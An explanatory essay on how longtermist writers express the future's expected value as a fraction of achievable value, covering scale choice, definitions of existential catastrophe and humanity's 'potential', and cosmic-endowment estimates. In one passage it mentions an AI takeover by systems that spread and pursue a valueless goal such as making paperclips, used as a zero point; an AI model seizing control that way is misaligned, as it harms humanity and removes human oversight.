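# Feasibility assumptions in estimates of how much value the future could capture

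## What does it mean to say that the future will capture a fraction of its possible value?

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism roughly as the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today, where "long-term" can mean thousands or even millions of years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the stronger thesis that the most important thing about present actions is their effect on the far future. They point out that humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammalian species, and that Earth may stay habitable for a billion years.

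Writers in this tradition often express their outlook as a percentage. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that humanity, if it survives, should expect to achieve less than 1% of the value open to it. He later raised his estimate to close to 10%, and then changed it to a range of 5% to 10%, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for a series from the research organisation Forethought. Such a percentage is the expected value of the future divided by the value of the best future the writer considers achievable, so it depends heavily on what the writer counts as achievable.

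### The numerator: expected value

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4. Calculating expected value therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

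When the outcomes are whole futures, the largest ones strongly affect the average. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number of them. But if one had otherwise expected 10 billion people to live in each century for a million years, a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years would multiply the expected number by 100.

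A percentage like MacAskill's makes sense only if the average exists, and it might not. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* starts from the Pasadena game, a gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 …, whose total depends on the order in which one adds the terms, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that the evidence about the far future plausibly supports a distribution with the same problem, at least for people who weigh lives equally whenever they occur, add up the value in them and are neutral about risk. Wilkinson also describes a stronger theory that may still be able to rank such prospects, but a ranking need not provide the number that a percentage requires.

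### Why a percentage needs a zero point and a ceiling

The numbers that represent value come from comparing outcomes with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If she finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, and neither is more correct.

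The fraction of Cardiff's value that Bangkok has depends on the scale. It is 75% on the first scale, 80% on the second, and 99% on a scale that puts Amsterdam at 100, Bangkok at 103 and Cardiff at 104. Temperature ratios also change with the scale. 20 degrees Celsius looks like twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length has a natural zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Values measured in this way have no natural zero, so their ratios become meaningful only if one adds a privileged zero option and measures from there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out.

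If the traveller takes Amsterdam as her zero, all three scales agree again: 0.75/1, (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) and (103 − 100)/(104 − 100) each come to 75%. The same calculation, applied to the future, gives the fraction of achievable value:

**fraction = (expected value − value of the zero point) ÷ (ceiling − value of the zero point)**

The ceiling is the value of the best achievable future. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the fraction, because the subtractions remove the constant, and neither does multiplying every value by a positive constant, because the division cancels it. The fraction depends on the probabilities, how good the futures are relative to one another, and which two futures the writer has picked as the zero point and ceiling.

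In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. They assign 0 to the extinction of all Earth-originating life and 1 to a "best feasible future", which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of one's probability distribution over value. On this scale, the future's expected value is the fraction of the best feasible future's value that it captures in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill compare ways to spend money or time, so their zero is instead the outcome if the resources are wasted. They call an option "near-best" if it gets most of the way from no benefit to the largest available benefit. A score of 90% on their scale therefore measures how good a decision is, not how well the future as a whole will go.

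Even extinction is not an obvious zero point, because aliens might eventually use some of the resources that humanity would have used. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations would split contested resources evenly and use them equally well, and that value grows in proportion to resources. They then subtract the alien value that humanity displaces from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the expected value without aliens is 10 out of a possible 100, and aliens would otherwise have taken half of the resources. The deduction is 10 × ½ ÷ 2 = 2.5, and the fraction drops from 10% to 7.5/97.5, or about 7.7%. On this scale, an artificial intelligence that filled space with worthless structures would have negative value, because it would crowd out aliens who might have done something good there. For comparisons with the risk of such a takeover, MacAskill and Trammell therefore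 suggest setting zero at a takeover by systems that spread, feel nothing and pursue a valueless goal such as making paperclips.

### Five futures and three ceilings

The values and probabilities below are invented, and extinction has a value of zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses the term "common-sense utopia" for a world with a hundred billion very happy people alive at any one time, living in freedom and peace on a restored Earth or beyond it.

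| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Patched-up present: civilisation lasts, somewhat better than now | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Common-sense utopia | 50 | 29% | 14.5 |
| Flourishing civilisation across many star systems | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Physical optimum: every reachable resource in its best use | 100,000 | one in a billion | 0.0001 |

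The expected value is about 29.5, and a third of it comes from a future with a 1% chance. Suppose also that existing institutions could at best deliver the common-sense utopia. Then 29.5 can be three very different percentages of the possible value, depending on which futures count as feasible.

| Ceiling | Value of ceiling | Fraction of achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| Best physically possible future | 100,000 | 0.03% |
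| Best future with at least a 1% chance | 1,000 | 3% |
| Best future that existing institutions could reach | 50 | 59% |

The largest fraction is 2,000 times the smallest. Two people could report 59% and 0.03% while agreeing about every probability and every value in the first table. Moving the zero point also changes the fractions, though much less in this example. With the patched-up present as zero, the three fractions become about 0.02%, 2% and 49%.

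The star-faring civilisation is above the lowest ceiling, so it scores 2,000% on that scale. If its probability rose from 1% to 5% and the probability of the patched-up present fell by the same amount, the expected value would be 69.1 and the fraction 138%. The fraction is sure to stay at or below 100% only if no future with a positive probability is above the ceiling. Anyone who sets a modest ceiling has to either leave the better futures out of the expected value or accept that the "fraction" can exceed 100%.

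It also matters whether a percentage covers all futures or, like MacAskill's 5% to 10%, only those in which civilisation survives. Forethought's essays split the expected value of the future into Surviving, the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future given survival. In one of them, *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill illustrates the split with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which multiply to 8% overall. In the table above, excluding extinction raises the 3% measured against the star-faring civilisation to 3.7%.

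All the values in the table are zero or more, but real futures might be worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, objects to scoring the future as a product of factors between zero and one, because such a product can never be negative. It suggests that the future might be bad on balance if, for example, people spread suffering wildlife across the universe or deny moral consideration to digital beings. The formula for the fraction can handle such futures if the expected value includes them. If half of the patched-up present's probability went instead to a future of widespread suffering with value −100, the expected value would fall from 29.5 to 2, and the fraction of what existing institutions could reach would fall from 59% to 4%. MacAskill says that his series generally leaves out net-negative futures to focus on improving good ones,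 though he allows that preventing net-negative futures might be the top priority on some values. This omission probably matters more than the choice between two ceilings for anyone who thinks such futures are likely.

### Three senses of "achievable"

In the widest sense, a future is achievable if the laws of physics permit it. Greaves and MacAskill reason partly in this way when they observe that there is no known scientific obstacle to settling space or creating conscious digital minds, and that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen. Their point is about possibility, so they still need probabilities to compute an expected value. A ceiling based on physics alone doesn't depend on probabilities, so the physical optimum in the example would be worth 100,000 whether its chance were one in a billion or one in ten.

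In a narrower sense, the possible futures are those that plausible institutions could reach from the present, so the order of events matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses moments of lock-in, when some distribution of power, set of values or institutional arrangement becomes effectively permanent. Its examples of what could be locked in include a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space. After a bad lock-in, a future can remain physically possible even though no one alive can bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a related assumption when they ask what people would do under "reasonably good conditions", meaning that no major blocker, such as an early lock-in, prevents a great future that most people are trying to bring about.

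The word can also refer to what people would choose after idealized reflection, meaning informed and unhurried thought about what they ultimately value. MacAskill appeals to such reflection so that readers who doubt that there are objective moral facts can still follow his argument. Where he writes of the correct moral view, they can substitute the preferences they would have at the end of an ideal reflective process. Physics and institutions determine which rows of the table can be the ceiling, while reflection determines the value in each row. Idealized reflection is also not a prediction of how people will behave. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people with superintelligent advisers might reach different conclusions from one another, or might have no interest in acting on them.

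The column of values deserves some suspicion because of the gambles it implies. On the invented numbers, a 0.1% chance of the physical optimum, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 100, twice that of a guaranteed common-sense utopia, so anyone who accepts those numbers and maximises expected value must take the gamble. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this kind of trade and reports its authors' common-sense intuition that no future is good enough to justify it.

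Suppose a person reflects, agrees with that intuition, and comes to value the star-faring civilisation at 60 and the physical optimum at 61, with the other values unchanged. The expected value is now 20.1, which is 33% of the value of the best physically possible future, 34% of the best with a 1% chance, and 40% of the best that existing institutions could reach. For this person the three ceilings are close together, so the dispute about physics and institutions matters much less.

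### How good a small fraction can be

In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, to put questions to Moorhouse during a week on Forethought's series in April 2026. Moorhouse warned in his answers of a "missing mood" when the value of the future is expressed as a fraction of the best feasible one. He thinks a future that scored close to zero might still be far better than the world today, with real joy, freedom and discovery, even though such a score makes it sound barren or at best neutral. Even the present world with all its harm and pain removed, he argues, may achieve only a tiny part of what a great future could.

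MacAskill allows for the same possibility in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* A medieval peasant would probably mistake a rich country today for Cockaigne, the mythical land of plenty, but the people who live there know it is far from perfect. MacAskill draws a different lesson from this than Moorhouse does: what looks like utopia now could also miss nearly all of the value that is possible. He argues that the fraction is what matters for someone deciding what to work on, and by construction, going from 50% to 60% is worth exactly as much as going from 0% to 10%.

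These positions are compatible, because a choice between two projects depends on how much value each would add, while Moorhouse is talking about what life in the resulting world would be like. In the first table, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.05% of the physical optimum and 100% of the best that existing institutions could reach. With either benchmark, it is worth five times as much as the patched-up present.

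## Which futures count as still possible when authors speak of humanity's potential?

Choosing a ceiling means deciding which futures are still possible. An existential catastrophe is usually defined as an event that destroys humanity's "potential", which implies the same decision. The standard definitions allow "potential" to mean either the value of the best future still achievable, which is the ceiling, or the value one should expect, which belongs in the numerator.

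### What Bostrom and Ord treat as possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to Convergence Analysis' essay on terminology, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. In the definition most people now cite, from his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), such a risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half covers outcomes in which people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship.

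Bostrom measures this development against "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest that could feasibly be reached. His categories of existential catastrophe depend on this idea: humanity may die out before maturity, survive but never reach it, reach it in an irreparably flawed way, or reach it without such flaws but ruin its prospects afterwards. One of his subtypes, which Convergence Analysis quotes, is "plateauing", where progress levels off somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. Bostrom therefore counts as possible many things that nobody yet knows how to build.

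The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and equates losing that potential with "getting locked into a bad set of futures". *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a note in which he explains that this potential is the set of all possible futures that remain open. He calls this an expansive idea of possibility because it includes whatever humanity could eventually achieve, even by means that nobody has invented. He argues that if our potential greatly exceeds the present, locking in the present would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may deprive the child of a great deal.

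Some readers find this too expansive. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that a civilisation living happily on Earth until the sun dies would count as an existential catastrophe if it never spread into space. The same would be true if everyone adopted an ethics that doesn't add up the welfare of all people who ever live. Arepo strongly favours adding it up, but thinks a definition shouldn't settle the matter.

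A set of futures also isn't a quantity, so it can't by itself be a ceiling or show how much an event has destroyed. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari points out that the set of open futures includes genocides and long periods of mass suffering. Extinction would remove those too, and it would be odd to count their removal as part of what makes extinction bad. She suggests restricting potential to the good futures, or speaking only of "positive" potential. Either change would exclude the terrible futures but leave open whether a wonderful future with a one-in-a-million chance adds as much to potential as the same future with an even chance. Ord writes that he made "a deliberate choice not to define" how the set determines our potential.

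### The best future that remains possible

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) examines three ways of turning the set of futures that remain possible into a number, and Ord considers two of them in an endnote. The simplest is to use the value of the best future in the set. A reply below *Venn diagrams* similarly describes destroying humanity's potential as preventing humanity from ever bringing about something near the best possible future.

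On this best-case reading, potential can stay level or fall but presumably never rise, since a future that is impossible now won't become possible later. It may also fall less often than it seems to. Greaves doubts that skipping a party makes a life with the soulmate one would have met there strictly impossible, because the two could still meet some other way. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it exactly. The chance is extremely small, but on the best-case reading a future counts as long as it is possible. Humanity therefore has the same potential the day after extinction as the day before, which makes this reading useless for defining existential catastrophe.

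Determinism wouldn't give a useful account of which futures are still possible. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, only one future was ever possible, so the best remaining future is the one that will actually happen. No event can lower that future's value, because every event is already part of it.

Greaves's other case needs no exotic physics. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so on the best-case reading no potential has been lost. Greaves thinks that the "escape hatch", though welcome, is too narrow to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. This is hard to disagree with for anyone who wants the term to cover permanent dictatorships, because real regimes will almost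 never have exactly zero chance of being overthrown.

### The dictatorship in numbers

Suppose, with invented values, that extinction is worth 0, life under the dictatorship until humanity's end 1, a free but mediocre future 20 and a great future 100. Before the takeover, which was too unlikely to affect the calculation, there was a 40% chance of the great future, a 50% chance of the mediocre one and a 10% chance of extinction, so the expected value was 0.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 50. Afterwards there is a 99% chance that the regime lasts and a 1% chance that it falls and the earlier probabilities return, so the expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49.

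On Greaves's remaining reading, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Suppose that before the takeover, perfect conduct would have given a 90% chance of the great future and a 10% chance of extinction by natural causes, for a value of 90. After the takeover, the value depends on whether "humanity" includes the dictator. If it does, the best course is for him to resign at once, and the value is 90 again. If it includes only his subjects, suppose their best efforts raise the chance of overthrow to 5% and they behave perfectly afterwards. The value is then 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.45.

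| Meaning of potential | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future that remains possible | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Expected value | 50 | 1.49 | 97% |
| Expected value if everyone, including the dictator, acts for the best | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| Expected value if only the subjects act for the best | 90 | 5.45 | 94% |

The best-case reading strangely treats a tiny chance of overthrow very differently from no chance. If the chance is one in a trillion, no potential has been lost. If it is exactly zero, the best remaining future is worth 1 instead of 100, so 99% has been lost. Expected value changes smoothly. If the chance of overthrow is *q*, the expected value after the takeover is 1 + 49*q*. How large a loss should count as a catastrophe is a matter of choice. Greaves suggests that a threshold of 90% would do but that 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover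 counts as a catastrophe at the 90% threshold if *q* is below about 8%, and at the 50% threshold if *q* is below about 49%.

### Expected value in place of potential

Greaves infers from the escape hatch that an event must sometimes count as an existential catastrophe solely because it moves a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones. In orthodox decision theory, expected value already captures such shifts. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that dropping the word "potential" from the definition would be less confusing. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where zero is the value of immediate, painless human extinction.

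The meaning chosen for "potential" affects how much a reduction in risk is worth. Ord's later paper *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* states that changing existential risk can have an expected value proportional to the entire size of humanity's long-term potential. In the example, preventing a one-percentage-point risk of the takeover is worth 1% of the difference between 50 and 1.49, or about 0.49. If potential meant the best case, the value would be 1% of 100, or 1, which is about twice as much.

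Ord had already helped to develop the expected-value approach five years before his book. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a regime that mass surveillance makes inescapable. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. A definition based on extinction would date the catastrophe to the eruption, although the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly dates it to the takeover. They then give humanity a slight chance of escaping the regime, and Bostrom's definition no longer gives a clear answer. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people should try to avoid it for the same reasons as before. But it is very odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, because the loss wasn't permanent.

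They argue that potential "isn't binary" and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If the regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, they count two catastrophes. Whether the second counts depends on how bad life under the regime is. On the numbers above, losing the last hope lowers the expected value from 1.49 to 1, a loss of only about a third. If life under the regime were worth nothing, it would lower the expected value from 0.5 to 0, a total loss.

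Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Their examples include the origin of life. An escape from the regime would also qualify, since it would raise the expected value from 1.49 to 50. They read Bostrom's definition as comparing humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, which makes failing to achieve a eucatastrophe itself a catastrophe. When the measure is expected value, that failure need not be a catastrophe.

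Unlike theirs, Greaves's definition requires a permanent loss. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants, after which life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She thinks it reasonable to exclude such cases, because the dangers people actually worry about would lower the value of the whole future. An event passes one test she offers if, for every later date, it removes a large fraction of the expected value of the future from that date onwards. The dictatorship passes this test, judged by the probabilities at the time of the takeover, even if someone eventually overthrows it.

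Another difference is whose probabilities to use. Suppose the regime's inner circle knows that nobody can overthrow it, while everyone else reasonably sees a 30% chance. On the public's evidence, the expected value is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 1 = 15.7. When the public learns the truth, the expected value drops to 1, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe, although it changed nothing about the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by using objective probabilities, which place the whole loss at the takeover. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of them was asked what these probabilities are. He suggested something like an average of the probabilities that many hypothetical observers would assign, but admitted to not having worked the idea out.

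Greaves leans towards probabilities based on evidence. She assesses the discovery by what it would cause instead of what it would indicate. Finding out about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so in her calculation its probability stays at 70%, the expected value stays at 15.7, and the discovery causes no loss. Her method is more complicated than theirs, but it starts from evidence people actually have.

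A participant in the same discussion raised an objection to using expected value. A small chance of an enormously valuable future can account for much of the total, so an event that removes that chance will look catastrophic even if everyone's most likely future is unchanged. In the earlier table of five futures, replacing the 1% chance of a star-faring civilisation with the patched-up present would reduce the expected value by about a third. Another participant replied that Bostrom has this kind of loss in mind, because a small chance of settling the galaxy carries much of the value. That reply only restates the objection unless one trusts the numbers assigned to the most valuable futures.

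### What humanity could do and what it would do

In ordinary speech, potential seems related to conduct. A gifted student who never works has potential, even if everyone expects her to waste it. The reading that assumes humanity takes the best course of action captures this. Unlike the best-case reading, it also allows for bad luck, since even perfect conduct may not prevent every disaster.

Greaves rejects the reading that assumes humanity will follow the best possible policy, because many existential catastrophes are frightening because of how people are likely to behave. Nobody expects a world heading for totalitarian rule to follow anything like the best policy, so assuming that it will excludes the scenario before anyone can ask how bad it is. On this reading, a tyranny that its own leaders could end tomorrow would not reduce humanity's potential, although an unstoppable asteroid still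 would.

Judging by the table, one way out is to idealise the subjects' conduct but not the dictator's, which restores the verdict that the takeover is a catastrophe. But this fits badly with Ord's own account. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Arepo's essay, he describes potential as what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human", and the dictator is one of them. Maheshwari has a more basic doubt. Ord invites his readers to think of humanity as a group agent, but a group agent needs some way of making decisions as a group, and humanity at present seems to lack one. Without it, "the best course of action" for humanity refers to a pattern of behaviour that no one can choose.

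Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about individuals. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, which would be worse than declining and letting someone else do it. Possibilism, as *Probabilism* defines it, requires an agent to do whatever belongs to the best course he could carry out over time, so the professor should accept. Actualism makes his obligation depend on what would actually happen, so he should decline. Measuring humanity's potential by its best conduct is possibilist, because it counts what humanity could do even if it wouldn't do it. Plain expected value is closer to actualism, since it allows for the likelihood that humanity will fall short. Critics of actualism complain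 that it excuses the professor because of his own vice. That complaint has less force for humanity as a whole, where the people who would suffer from a bad decision are often not the ones who would make it.

### What can be said for the best-case reading

The obvious fix is to count only "live" possibilities and ignore those as remote as a quantum fluctuation. In the example, the takeover cuts the chance of a great future from 40% to 0.4%. If a possibility needs at least a 5% chance to count as live, the value of the best live future falls from 100 to 1, and the takeover is a catastrophe, as it is when measured by expected value. If a 0.1% chance is enough, the best live future is still worth 100. The future at the 99.99th percentile, which MacAskill and Trammell use as their benchmark, is also still worth 100.

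Greaves anticipates this defence in a footnote. She argues that the line between live and bare possibilities must depend on how large the probabilities are, and that this leads most naturally to expected value. The claim about probabilities seems right, but expected value isn't the only option, because a cut-off also uses probabilities, without averaging anything. A cut-off is crude, though. If it were set at 5%, an event that reduced the chance of a great future from 90% to 6% would count as destroying no potential, and someone who cares about the escape hatch should care about that loss too.

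Ord probably wouldn't defend the pure best-case reading. He says in *The Precipice* that existential catastrophes include cases with "some remote chance of recovery", and that he leaves the thresholds vague. He also expects every dystopia to end eventually, but thinks humanity would then be much more likely than before to collapse or die out rather than fulfil its potential. Convergence Analysis quotes the first remark and Arepo quotes the second. Both remarks depend on how probable recovery is, as well as on whether it is possible.

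There are practical reasons to keep the word "potential". One participant in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report thought the expected-value definition was true but had to be translated before it meant anything in practice, whereas "potential" was easier to use and worked across many value systems. Replacing the word also makes the concept less precise. Arepo argues that once "unrecoverable" means only "unlikely to recover", there is little reason to separate recoverable from unrecoverable states, and that on pessimistic enough assumptions the world may already be in an unrecoverable one. Bostrom has conceded part of this. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against his rule of putting existential risk first, quotes him as saying that the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. Greaves is not troubled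 by the vagueness of "a large fraction", because she thinks the concept is vague in the same way.

The best-case reading is more defensible as a ceiling on achievable value. If the ceiling were expected value instead, the fraction humanity could expect to achieve would be expected value divided by itself, which is 100% both in a free world and under the dictatorship. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. That distinction requires a denominator that isn't already reduced to allow for expected waste, and so does MacAskill's estimate that humanity will probably achieve a tenth or less of what it could. Greaves's argument concerns the definition of catastrophe and doesn't rule out using the best case for this purpose.

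The ceiling, meaning the value of the best possible future, has to be set as of a particular date. Before the takeover, the best case was worth 100 and the expected value was 50. Suppose that the regime then removes every way out, so that the only remaining future is worth 1. Humanity now achieves 100% of its potential if the ceiling is the best future still possible, but 1% if it is the best future that was possible before the takeover.

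## How high is the upper limit if only physics sets it?

The most generous upper limit includes every future that the laws of physics permit from today onwards. It depends on the cosmic endowment, which is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. Writers usually estimate the endowment by multiplying a handful of quantities and converting the result into human lives. Some of these quantities come from physics, but the rest are guesses about engineering, minds and motives. Changing one of these guesses can alter the total more than adding or removing billions of galaxies.

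### Astronomical waste

An influential early estimate comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, who asked how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Stars are already shining on empty space, so energy that could support people is going to waste. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and credits it with about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by 13 zeros). A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. The number of minds that the supercluster could run at once is then

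**10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸**

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second by Bostrom's estimate. His more cautious estimate leaves out digital people and assumes that 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives. Leaving out digital minds makes the total 10¹⁵ times smaller for the same number of stars.

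Bostrom nonetheless concludes that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His conclusion depends on giving significant weight to the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, without heavily discounting the future. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, writers now typically use that phrase for the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong, rather than in its original sense of the loss from one that starts late.

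### The endowment as a product

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extended the calculation to everything a civilisation could reach. The passage, reposted online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, describes self-replicating probes that travel at up to 99% of the speed of light and build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, around each star. The collectors power computers that run emulations, or simulations of whole human brains. According to an EA Forum wiki entry, Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are within reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, gives his totals as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated lives.

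With the higher number of stars, the calculation looks like this:

| Factor | Rounded value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁹ | Physics of cosmic expansion, plus an engineering assumption about speed |
| Stars per galaxy | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | Astronomical observation |
| Usable energy per star | 10⁴⁴ joules | Physics of starlight, plus an engineering assumption that collectors catch most of it |
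| Operations per joule | 10²¹ | Engineering, within a limit set by thermodynamics |
| Operations per life | 10²⁷ | Assumption about minds |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 10²⁰ stars. Together they supply 10⁶⁴ joules, assuming that each star gives out 10²⁶ watts for 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years. That is enough energy for 10⁸⁵ operations, and dividing by 10²⁷ operations per life gives 10⁵⁸ lives. The last row assumes that an emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations per second for a century, with some rounding.

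The number of galaxies comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), and the number of stars per galaxy is the figure that makes the product 10²⁰. That second number is on the low side. Armstrong and Sandberg put 5 × 10²² stars and 1.7 × 10¹¹ bright galaxies in the visible universe, or about 300 billion stars per galaxy, which is twelve times as many.

The computing factors are much less certain. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes four times as many stars as Bostrom does, but only 10⁴² operations per second for each, compared with his 10⁴⁷. It estimates that a human-equivalent mind needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per second per synapse. It also calls it doubtful that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse. If the stars shine for 10¹⁸ seconds, these inputs give about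 10⁵⁵ lives, a thousandth of Bostrom's total.

A commenter below the reposted passage has a deeper worry about the last row, which is that counting lives suits small, short-lived creatures with separate identities. Digital beings might be nearly immortal and easy to copy, or might live in swarms where the individual isn't what matters most, so it would be unclear how many human lives such a future was worth. The row's estimate also depends on emulations having experiences. Physics alone can't settle either question, so even the "physical" limit depends on a theory of minds and of what is good for them.

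The table doesn't include motivation. Armstrong and Sandberg stipulate that humanity has "a collective burning desire to colonise the universe", though they think people are unlikely to focus on one goal to that extent. A ceiling based on physics can fairly ignore motivation because it concerns what people could do if they wanted to, but a forecast has to account for it.

### How far a civilisation could travel

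Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even light leaving Earth today could never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region inside this boundary the "affectable universe". It contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe.

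The region shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of its volume, so the upper limit hardly changes on the timescale of human history. A million years of delay would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by even one part in five billion, which supports Bostrom's preference for safety over speed.

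The speed of travel matters much more. A spacecraft that keeps up a constant fraction of the speed of light can cover that fraction of the distance light can, so the volume within reach scales with the cube of the fraction. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could.

Armstrong and Sandberg matched each type of rocket with a speed from which it could stop a probe. Fixed launchers at home could supply the energy for departure, but the probe has to carry the fuel for braking. A fission-powered probe needs a launch mass of about 31 tonnes to bring a 30-gram replicator to rest from half the speed of light. From 99% of light speed, it would need 2.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms, more than the mass of Jupiter.

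| Rocket | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion |

The antimatter probes reach 36 times as many galaxies as the fission probes. If both kept their launch speeds, the ratio would be only about 8, the cube of 0.99 ÷ 0.5. But these probes coast, and the expansion of space slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord suggests that a civilisation could avoid much of this loss by making many shorter trips and accelerating again at each stop. The choice of route alone changes the ratio by a factor of four or five.

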